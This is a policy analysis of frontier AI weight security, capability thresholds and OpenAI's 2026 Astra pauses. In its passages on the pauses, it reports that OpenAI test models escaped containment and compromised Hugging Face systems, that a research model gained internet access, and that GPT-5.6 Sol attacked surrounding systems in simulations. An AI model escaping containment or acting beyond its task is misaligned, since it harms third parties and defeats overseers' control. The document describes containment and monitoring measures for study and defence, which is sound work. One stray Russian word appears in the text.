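Version 3.1 also clarified that the threshold for automated AI research refers to a doubling in the overall rate at which AI abilities improve, not a doubling of researchers' productivity. This can considerably change when the threshold applies, because progress depends on computing power as well as staff. AI Lab Watch guesses that AI systems which made a company's employees ten times as fast would only triple its progress. If every tenfold gain in speed triples progress, and smaller gains follow the same pattern, doubling progress would require employees to work about four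 times as fast.

### Whether one company's restraint makes the world safer

All of these revisions raise the question of what a developer achieves by holding back alone. Suppose a company pauses for 90 days because its security is not ready. Its competitors catch up or move ahead, and a thief who cannot get the company's model steals an equally capable one from a competitor. The company has then lost customers and influence, possibly to a less careful developer, and the thief has the dangerous capability anyway.

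The strength of this argument depends on how many other developers have similar models and how well they protect them. The table gives the chance that a thief obtains at least one such model, if thefts from different companies are independent. In each case, one company initially faces a 30% chance of theft, then secures its weights completely.

| Companies with a similar model | Chance of at least one theft before | Chance after one company secures its weights | Reduction |
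|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 30 points |
| 2, the other also at 30% | 51% | 30% | 21 points |
| 5, the others also at 30% | 83% | 76% | 7 points |
| 2, the other at 90% | 93% | 90% | 3 points |

In this example, one company's security always helps, but it helps little if there are many competitors or one very careless one. The true benefit could be even smaller, because a thief who fails at one company may try harder at another. The argument that one company's security helps little is weakest for a company well ahead of the rest, which is likely to cross a threshold first and may have the only weights in the world with the dangerous ability. That company gains the most safety from protecting its weights during its lead, but requirements triggered only at release could leave them without that protection for much of that time.

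A 90-day pause would cut a company's six-month lead to about three months, and would put a company with a two-month lead behind. The второй company would have a serious competitive reason not to pause, but a much weaker reason not to prepare security in advance, which can make the pause unnecessary. Strict controls still slow research, but Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 suggests that a company can reasonably adopt at least a moderate standard without waiting for others.

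A company with weak security can also lose its lead. AI Lab Watch argues that if competitors can immediately steal models that greatly accelerate AI research, the company that built them cannot spend much time on safety without being overtaken. A company therefore needs security to be able to slow down later, on this view. But like the companies, the newsletter expects SL5 to slow development considerably and make any company that adopts it alone less competitive. It concludes that strong security requires coordination.

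Google DeepMind attaches a similar condition to SL4, the highest level it recommends. It recommends SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities, at a comparable cost, but adds that this "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". Anyone with enough computing power who stole such a model might quickly use it to build far more powerful ones, which the company thinks could be catastrophic. It accepts that SL4 may substantially slow innovation, and believes that its security recommendations in general will be of limited use to society unless every leading developer follows them. Anthropic argued mainly that one company may be unable to meet the highest standards, while Google DeepMind argues that doing so alone would achieve little. The table gives this some support for a company with several equally advanced competitors,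 but not for one that is well ahead.

Google DeepMind first recommended a security level for each of its thresholds in February 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) described these levels as the minimum that the whole field should apply. AI Lab Watch quotes a passage from the framework stating that the company's own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The overview of version 3.0 repeats that effective protection requires adoption by the whole field, but omits the statement about the company's own adoption.

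A company can use such conditions to justify weak protection, so their details matter. Google DeepMind may accept security that only matches what others apply to similar models. If two companies both followed that rule, each could stay at SL2 by citing the other's security. OpenAI allows itself to reduce safeguards only after rigorously confirming that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than that developer. Two companies could not both use this rule to justify the same low level of protection, since each would have to be more protective than the other.

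AI Lab Watch wanted companies to say what security they would consider appropriate if they had no competitors, to admit when they fell short of it, and to call openly for coordination. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy comes close to this by making separate recommendations for the industry and reporting on the gap. The new version is more candid but commits Anthropic to less, and disclosing that a state could steal the weights does not make them harder to steal.

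To coordinate, companies would also need a way to check that others are complying. They keep the details of their security secret, partly to avoid helping attackers, and AI Lab Watch points out that a company cannot simply demonstrate its security level even if it wants to, so each can reasonably suspect its competitors of cutting corners on security. Google DeepMind's condition for SL4 has the same problem, because there is no agreed way to establish that the whole field has reached that level.

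## 2024 to 2026: judging a model's threshold before training ends

A company that has strong security ready must still decide when to switch it on. To do that, its staff must judge during training whether a model has crossed a capability threshold or soon will. Evidence from 2024 to 2026 shows that checkpoint tests, forecasts and compute counts can all be badly wrong. Some companies have responded by protecting a model until they can show that it is not dangerous.

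### What a test of a checkpoint can miss

Reinforcement learning can add a great deal of ability that a test at the end of pretraining would miss. Anthropic's chief science officer published data on this in December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, does not depend on reinforcement learning.

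Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of general ability. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Anyone who judged these models by loss alone would have rated the three Sonnets as equals and put GPT-4.5 ahead of o3. The test set-ups behind the index results differed, so the three-point gap between the first two Sonnets may mean little, but the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is harder to attribute to those differences.

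Testers can partly make up for the training a checkpoint hasn't yet had by fine-tuning it on the skill that worries them. But the developer's own reinforcement learning may run much longer and use better tasks, so a short fine-tuning run gives only a lower bound on what the finished model will be able to do.

Even late checkpoints of one model can differ in cyber capability. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network that would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial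 control system in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier checkpoint had failed to complete it.

Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement on The Last Ones. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour about 18% of the time. The industrial result makes a real improvement more likely. Either way, a developer that had tested only the earlier checkpoint would have recorded that the model could not attack the industrial system.

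A test that ends too early can also underestimate a model. AISI let the model use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and its performance was still improving at that limit. AISI expected more computing power to produce better results, so its scores understate what a patient attacker could get from the same weights. On a harder network that AISI tested later in the year, the median successful attempt by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lasted 42.6 hours, so a 24-hour test would have missed at least half of those successes.

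Testers can make many attempts in parallel, but studying failures, building better tools and trying again must be done in sequence. Tests that involve people are slower still. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes trials in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. Such a trial may end too late for its results to apply to the current model, as Anthropic found with its own laboratory studies.

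This delay lengthens the exposure by the same amount. In the Heron example, a test revealed the dangerous ability on 1 September, 22 days after the model acquired it. If staff had started the test that day and needed 30 days to bring out the ability, they would have found it on 1 October, after 52 days. With a 90-day security upgrade, the weights would then have stayed under weaker protection for 142 days after the model crossed the threshold, instead of 112. Heron would also have entered internal use on the day the result arrived.

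### How far ability moves from one model to the next

Slow tests are a problem when abilities grow quickly, as they have in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed twice as long, six months, between full rounds of tests. The later model is one of OpenAI's coding models, so some of the gain may come from specialisation, but a thief who stole its weights would still benefit from that gain.

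AISI's results from December 2026 show an even sharper change. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

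| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer. The models had some advantages a real attacker might lack. Nobody was actively defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, but a thief would try to remove those too, which makes the result more relevant to theft.

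The change from no successes to all successes exaggerates how suddenly the underlying skill improved. An attack with many steps succeeds only if every step does, so a moderate improvement in reliability at each step can turn almost certain failure into probable success. If a model has a 90% chance of completing each of 32 independent steps, it completes the whole attack about 3% of the time (0.9 to the power of 32). If its chance at each step rises to 99%, it succeeds about 72% of the time.

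Tests made up of many separate tasks give a more gradual picture. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding new weaknesses in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top category. These are large gains, but GPT-5.6 Sol plainly had some of the skill already. (It also did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the labels are a poor guide to what a model finds difficult.)

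A developer can therefore get earlier warning by measuring partial progress. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 never finished the attack but completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22. A developer who recorded only complete attacks would have had no warning before Mythos. Developers cannot tell from the step count how many months remain before a model can finish the attack, because a few difficult steps may hold it back for a long time or hardly at all.

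### Forecasts from smaller models and earlier results

A developer has to extrapolate to estimate how many months remain. This works best for pretraining loss. OpenAI designed GPT-4's training software to behave predictably at different scales, so that small runs would indicate how a large one would turn out. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Loss also takes little compute to measure throughout a run and needs no elicitation.

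Predicting a particular ability from loss is much harder. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models' pretraining loss with their results on English and Chinese tests. Some abilities appear only after loss falls below a certain level, so the results of models with higher loss are not enough to predict every ability of a model with lower loss. Suppose that level is 2.2 for one ability. Ten smaller models with losses between 2.3 and 3.0 will all do no better than chance, and no curve fitted to their scores will show where improvement begins.

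A developer can also misjudge its own new methods if it tests them only in small runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In an invented example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A developer that applied the small run's figure to the large run would underestimate its effective compute by a factor of about 3.6. That error is nearly as large as the fourfold increase in effective compute after which Anthropic's early policies required a new round of tests.

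Another approach extends the trend in models' test scores without considering how the models work. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale. Each model gets a number for ability and each test gets a number for difficulty, and a model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on this scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

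Ho and colleagues tested such a forecast by extending the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024. It only slightly underestimated the following year's models, probably because reasoning models had arrived. They had deliberately chosen a date just before that change, so the test was close to a worst case. Trend forecasts of general ability a year ahead look fairly good, but a single number for ability can hide an unusual strength. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a software test and worse on one involving images. A security rule would need forecasts for individual skills such as hacking, which can depart from the trend in the same way.

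AISI's forecasts for cybersecurity had a larger error. AISI measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time human experts need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time at 80% reliability was 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded the earlier projections.

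Such an error can use up the whole safety margin. Suppose a dangerous threshold lies at four times the current task length, or two doublings away, and a security upgrade takes 12 months. If the developer assumes a doubling time of eight months, it expects to reach the threshold in 16 months, four months after an upgrade started now would finish. If the true doubling time is 4.7 months, a model reaches the threshold after 9.4 months, and its weights have weaker protection for the 2.6 months until the upgrade is complete.

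Even the trend in loss has changed abruptly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, studied OpenAI's published figures for 13 models, all measured on text from the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity, another way of expressing loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the new rate, loss falls as much in about seven weeks as it used to in a year. Radar Digital reports that general measures of ability did not speed up as much, and researchers do not agree on why. A company that predicted dangerous abilities from loss would now have to guess which of the two trends those abilities will follow.

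Ho and colleagues also tried to detect such accelerations automatically. In simulations, their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average when the data contained none. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further, not as proof. A security rule could likewise use a detection to require extra tests, but not the full upgrade.

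None of these studies measures the error that matters most for a training-time trigger, which is the difference between a developer's prediction of one dangerous skill from a checkpoint and the finished model's result. Developers could collect this data themselves. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, suggests that before a large run, developers tell the public or their governments how much compute they will use, when training will end, and whether they expect the model to approach a risk threshold. Outsiders could check whether these statements are consistent with each other and later compare them with the results. Belfield accepts that perfect prediction is impossible and wants companies to explain how they will watch for surprises during the run.

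### Why training compute is a poor substitute

The same number of training operations produces a more capable model each year, which is a problem for thresholds such as the 10^26 operations in SB 1047 and the export rule. Ho and colleagues estimated the rate of this improvement.

The analysis first measured the effect of compute alone by comparing models within three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta used the same methods but different amounts of compute. The analysis then measured how much the ability of the best models had risen beyond what their compute could explain. On the scale used, ability rises by 0.168 units each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and better methods add about 0.297 units a year. A year of better methods therefore raises ability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

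Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today and a sixth as many, about 1.7 × 10^25, a year later. A rule that applies above 10^26 operations would not cover the later model, though it would be just as dangerous. At the prices used earlier for SB 1047, training it would cost about $23 million, also far below the bill's $100 million minimum.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The central estimates for the three Llama families are about fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold, and the full range runs from no gain to a fiftyfold gain.

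| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 50 times | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

Ho and colleagues also assumed that better methods help equally at every scale, but Davidson's point about small runs casts doubt on that. A legislator could not safely use these numbers to set a threshold years in advance, but they do show that a fixed threshold probably loses much of its coverage within a year or two.

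Kaplan states that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, that figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply to the post notes that because Kaplan said only "most", the largest models, such as Claude Mythos, could have used more. A rule set at 10^26 might therefore have covered Anthropic's most dangerous model but missed others that were nearly as dangerous.

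凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone can miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

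A tenfold cut in the limit restores coverage only temporarily. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, an ability that needs 10^26 operations when the cut takes effect will need less than 10^25 about 15 months later. Legislators could keep lowering the limit, but each cut would cover more small companies and more harmless models. Compute is therefore a weak basis for deciding which weights need security against states. It is still useful for deciding which developers have to test their models and report on them, since a needless test costs much less than needless security of that kind.

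OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that loss is a better common measure, and that developers should use it to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Each company would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls loss a good candidate for one such measure and quotes a comment that it is much better than compute alone because much recent progress has come from efficiency.

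Loss captures better pretraining methods, which an operation count misses, but as the Sonnet models show, it does not capture reinforcement learning. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may bring risks of its own. A security rule based on loss would create a similar incentive, since a developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and gain the remaining ability later without triggering the stronger protection. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text. Anthropic instead proposes to judge models by a combination of their final abilities, their ability to evade monitoring and the part AI plays in developing new systems, with outside evaluators working inside the laboratories. That would be more informative than loss, but it would bring back all the difficulties of testing.

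### Protecting a model until tests exclude danger

Developers need a rule for cases where tests, forecasts and compute all leave doubt about whether a model has reached a threshold. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, the developer applies the stronger protection unless it can show that the model is safely below the threshold. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and OpenAI used the same wording about Astra in August 2026, when its tests were still preliminary. OpenAI had already begun in December 2025 to plan and test as if each new model could reach its "High" level in cybersecurity. According to TechInformed, a model at this level could, for example, break into well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws.

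The rule produces more false alarms but fewer misses. An invented example shows when this is worthwhile. A developer tests 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. For the dangerous models, the tests give clear evidence of danger in 4 cases, an unclear result in 5, and a false all-clear in 1. For the 90 harmless models, they give a correct all-clear in 60 cases, an unclear result in 29, and a false alarm in 1. Stronger protection costs $50 million per model in lost research time. The last three columns give the total cost if each dangerous model left under weak protection causes an average of $100 million, $1 billion or $5 billion of damage. An average of $1 billion could represent, for example, a 2% chance of a theft that causes $50 billion of damage.

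| When the developer protects a model | False alarms | Misses | Total at $100 million per miss | At $1 billion | At $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After clear evidence of danger | 1 | 6 | $0.85 billion | $6.25 billion | $30.25 billion |
| Unless tests rule out danger | 30 | 1 | $2.05 billion | $2.95 billion | $6.95 billion |
| Always | 90 | 0 | $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |

In this example, the "cannot rule out" rule is the cheapest option if a miss costs between $340 million and about $3 billion. Below that range, it is cheaper to wait for clear evidence, and above it, to protect everything. The argument for the rule therefore depends on the harm being large and the controls being fairly cheap. The rule is better suited to a standard such as ASL-3, which Anthropic said it had put in place at reasonable cost, than to SL5.

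A company that counted only its own losses from a theft might honestly estimate the cost of a miss at $100 million and prefer to wait, even if the cost to society was $5 billion.

The two rules based on tests give developers opposite incentives on test quality. A developer that must protect a model only after clear evidence of danger saves money by using a weak test. Under a rule that requires protection until tests rule out danger, a weak test costs the developer money because it leaves more harmless models with unclear results. The second rule rewards better tests, but it also puts pressure on staff to treat unclear results as ruling out danger.

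During training, staff also have to allow for improvements before the next test, as Anthropic's October 2024 policy required. A checkpoint may have to be well below the threshold to meet this standard, so the rule in effect creates a safety buffer without anyone having to measure it in compute.

The rule becomes less useful as models approach the threshold. Suppose the tests in the example grow so easy for new models that 84 of the 90 harmless ones get an unclear result, 5 are cleared and 1 is wrongly judged dangerous. None of the 10 dangerous models is cleared. The developer then protects 95 of the 100 models at a cost of $4.75 billion, almost as much as protecting all of them, and still pays for tests that hardly affect its decisions.

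In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that it was increasingly hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the lower threshold for automated AI research. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with releasing the model under ASL-3 but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and was not on track to reliably give the right answer for Opus 5.

Outsiders can do little to check such a judgement from published evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with this threat. The risk report relied substantially on unpublished material, including internal research tests and Anthropic's own monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR saw a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions, access that most outsiders could not get.

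For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR study much more of its internal evidence, but much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about how to put it together. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

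For Claude Opus 4.6, this uncertainty had little effect on weight security. The lower research threshold called for ASL-3 protection, which Anthropic already had, so misjudging it would not have changed the security required. The upper threshold called for protection against states, which Anthropic had not yet specified, so doubt about that threshold would have forced it to find a stopgap or delete the weights. A "cannot rule out" rule is therefore easiest to follow when the developer has already built the next level of protection. Without that protection, the developer has a strong motive to conclude that it can rule out the danger.

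## July to November 2026: OpenAI applies stricter security to a model in development

In August 2026, after tests of Astra, a model still in development, gave worrying results, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for the model in cybersecurity. It tightened its security and paused part of the work, although its policy still contained no security standard for Critical models.

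Containment failures also influenced OpenAI's decisions. In July, OpenAI models under test broke out of their environment and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face, and in September a research model gained limited internet access. Astra was not involved in the July incident, but OpenAI discussed that incident and the Astra finding together. It therefore takes some care to work out which of them caused each pause, and how much of the new security protected the weights from theft.

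### From the first finding to its confirmation

OpenAI published the finding on 7 August, within a day of reaching it. It based the finding on several days of tests and on experts' assessments. Under its policy, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks.
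- Given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish.

OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. It introduced stricter controls for its more capable models, including isolated test environments and stronger weight protection, and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. It also promised to work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test Astra's abilities.

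On 18 August, OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. In the meantime, it trained and tested models on a smaller scale to see how they behaved and whether its safeguards worked. Some work on Astra already met the new requirements, but a "significant number of workloads" remained paused until staff had moved them to more secure environments. OpenAI gave priority to moving safety and alignment research (work on making models behave as intended).

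The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model OpenAI had given that rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

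OpenAI said it would release the model soon. According to Fortune (2026), only a handful of partners would get its most advanced cyber abilities.

Confirmation came 25 days after the first announcement. A rule that required a firm finding would have left Astra's weights under the controls for a High model during that time. The "cannot rule out" rule imposed the stricter requirement nearly four weeks earlier, but the weights were better protected only once the new controls were in place, and OpenAI did not give that date.

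### Which event caused each pause

The 18 August post introduced the July incident and the Astra finding together before describing the slowdown, so a reader could easily have attributed the whole slowdown to the finding. In September, OpenAI specified that the two-week pause had followed the July incident and that staff had used it to strengthen isolation, network controls, monitoring and alignment training. The pause also affected some of Astra's training.

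The finding clearly led OpenAI to pause Astra work that fell short of the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its policy required.

It is less clear why OpenAI held back its largest run. OpenAI said it was raising its standards for the safety and security of the training environment and wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended. Both events had made that work more urgent. The run was apparently meant for future versions of Astra, so holding it back did not necessarily delay the version OpenAI was preparing to release.

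The table also includes the second pause, in September.

| What OpenAI paused | When | Cause | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters, if they could run code or use tools with internet access | From July; OpenAI restored the work case by case | July incident | Containment |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks; OpenAI gave no exact dates | July incident | Containment and alignment |
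| Astra work that did not meet the new requirements | From 7 August; a significant number of workloads still paused on 18 August | Astra finding | Containment, with some weight security |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold on 18 August; restarted on 28 August | Probably both | Containment and alignment |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | September incident | Containment |

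Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Only the pause that began on 7 August was clearly triggered by a capability threshold. The two-week pause would presumably have happened even if Astra had turned out weaker. Without the July incident, OpenAI's policy would still have given it a reason to stop some Astra work in August, but probably not to interrupt training on its other models.

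### How much of the new security protected the weights

Only the first of OpenAI's three posts between 7 August and 1 September mentions protecting weights, referring to "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". OpenAI did not specify which attackers these measures were meant to stop, how many employees could still access the weights, or whether the measures covered checkpoints from earlier in training. Outsiders therefore cannot tell where the new protections fall on RAND's scale.

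The weights already had some protection before August. OpenAI had released its first model treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and its policy requires protecting High models against theft during development. AI Lab Watch had judged the planned controls for that level to be around SL2 or slightly better. Astra's weights therefore probably moved from near SL2 or SL3 to an unknown higher level.

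Some of the changes that OpenAI described on 18 August would also make model weights harder to steal. The company reduced employees' and systems' permanent access rights, improved its security logs, and designed its networks so that compromising one service would not be enough to reach the internet. Someone who broke into a research machine would find it harder to send a checkpoint out.

The pauses did little to prevent theft, because the existing checkpoints stayed in storage. Moving work to new environments requires extra care, because staff may create new copies of the weights and then have to find and delete the old ones.

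In September, OpenAI said that a model like Astra could cause severe cyber harm if malicious people used it for attacks or if it took harmful actions that nobody had authorised. A thief would be one of those malicious people, but the safeguards OpenAI described against them were refusals, filters and the detection of abusive accounts. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a considerable improvement for a model on OpenAI's servers, but it does not apply to a stolen copy.

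Better behaviour by the model would not reduce the danger of theft either. In OpenAI's simulated tests, run without active safeguards, a model could attack surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases and Astra in none. These results are useful evidence about containment, but a model that behaves well is at least as valuable to a thief as one that does not. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports Anthropic's position that its own guardrails prevent the kinds of behaviour that might require such a pause, but even if they do, Anthropic's weights need just as much protection.

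### What the new controls cost

OpenAI's most precise estimate of overhead was for monitoring, which it estimated used compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. The share varied substantially between workloads. Inference means running a model to produce output, and reinforcement learning needs a lot of it because the model has to attempt every task.

In the earlier example, a run on 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each costs $4.8 million a day. If 60,000 of those chips do inference that needs monitoring, and monitoring takes 20% as much computing power as the inference, it would require the equivalent of another 12,000 chips. That would add $576,000 a day, or 12%, to the cost of the run.

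This is a cost of containment, since monitoring tracks what models do. Part of it predates the Astra finding, because OpenAI already required monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because of the finding, OpenAI extended the requirement to all other use of Astra with tools.

The "great cost and delays" that OpenAI reported also came mostly from containment, and OpenAI gave no figure for them. A two-week pause that idled a run of the size in the example would have wasted up to $67 million of computing time, but OpenAI continued smaller experiments and may have used many of the chips for other work. A company that pauses can also fall behind its competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that OpenAI said its pauses in training and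 evaluation hurt it competitively.

OpenAI expected that, after release, the safeguards against misuse and unauthorised actions would mistakenly slow or stop some of customers' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

OpenAI gave no separate cost for weight security. It also did not say whether it had only encrypted stored checkpoints, which would probably disrupt research very little, or had restricted researchers' access to the weights as well.

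### A second pause, and documentation for training runs

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It did so because of the September incident, not a new capability finding, and staff used the pause to investigate and close the gap. On 23 October, KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that OpenAI had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, and had barred internet access for frontier training. The three weeks between the end of the pause and this report may mean that staff restarted the work in stages, or that OpenAI announced the restart late.

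The September pause covered more of OpenAI's work than the one on 7 August, and OpenAI did not need to measure any dangerous ability before imposing it. An incident is easier to recognise than a capability threshold, and responding to incidents can work reasonably well for containment if early ones do limited damage. But an incident is a poor trigger for weight security requirements, because the incident would be the theft of the weights.

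On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This trigger depends on neither incidents nor thresholds. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration, because each new level of ability can bring surprises that make a rigorous case difficult. Its first guidelines covered technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

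SB 1047, which OpenAI had opposed, would have required developers to have a written safety and security protocol before they began training a covered model. The requirements in OpenAI's proposal would start later, but they would apply to every frontier reinforcement learning run, regardless of test results.

If such a document also had to show that the weights were secure, it could serve as a training-time trigger for weight security. In the Heron example, reinforcement learning starts on 1 July 2027, 40 days before the model crosses the dangerous threshold. A security upgrade begun that day would finish in time if it took 30 days, but if it took 90 days and training continued, the dangerous weights would be exposed for 50 days. Requiring the developer to finish the upgrade before starting reinforcement learning would prevent this exposure, but training would stop for 90 days unless work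 had begun during pretraining.

### Safeguards by stage

In November, OpenAI described the whole system as it then stood. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages. A model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the main protections at each one:

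- **Research:** Staff train, test and use the model in isolated environments without internet access. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring.
- **Internal deployment:** Employees use the model for real work, where it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI relies mainly on alignment, filters and monitoring.
- **External deployment:** Individuals and organisations outside OpenAI use the model. The company relies mainly on alignment, filters and investigation of suspicious use after the fact.

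OpenAI gave three reasons for its strict controls during research. Models at that stage have not finished the safety training and reviews that release requires. Researchers sometimes use larger set-ups than customers do, such as the 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that no person checks one by one. The first reason also applies to theft, because a model stolen at that stage would not have finished its safety training and reviews.

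OpenAI can relax isolation once it has evidence that a model behaves as intended, and it has to do so if employees are to use the model for ordinary work. But a model's good behaviour does not make its weights less dangerous if they are stolen, so protection against theft should stay at least as strong when the model moves from research to internal use. OpenAI could miss this if a safety review covers only whether isolation can be relaxed.

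EconoTimes reports that OpenAI also held back several later models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet the new standards, and that the company accepted slower releases in return for greater confidence.

### The unrevised Preparedness Framework

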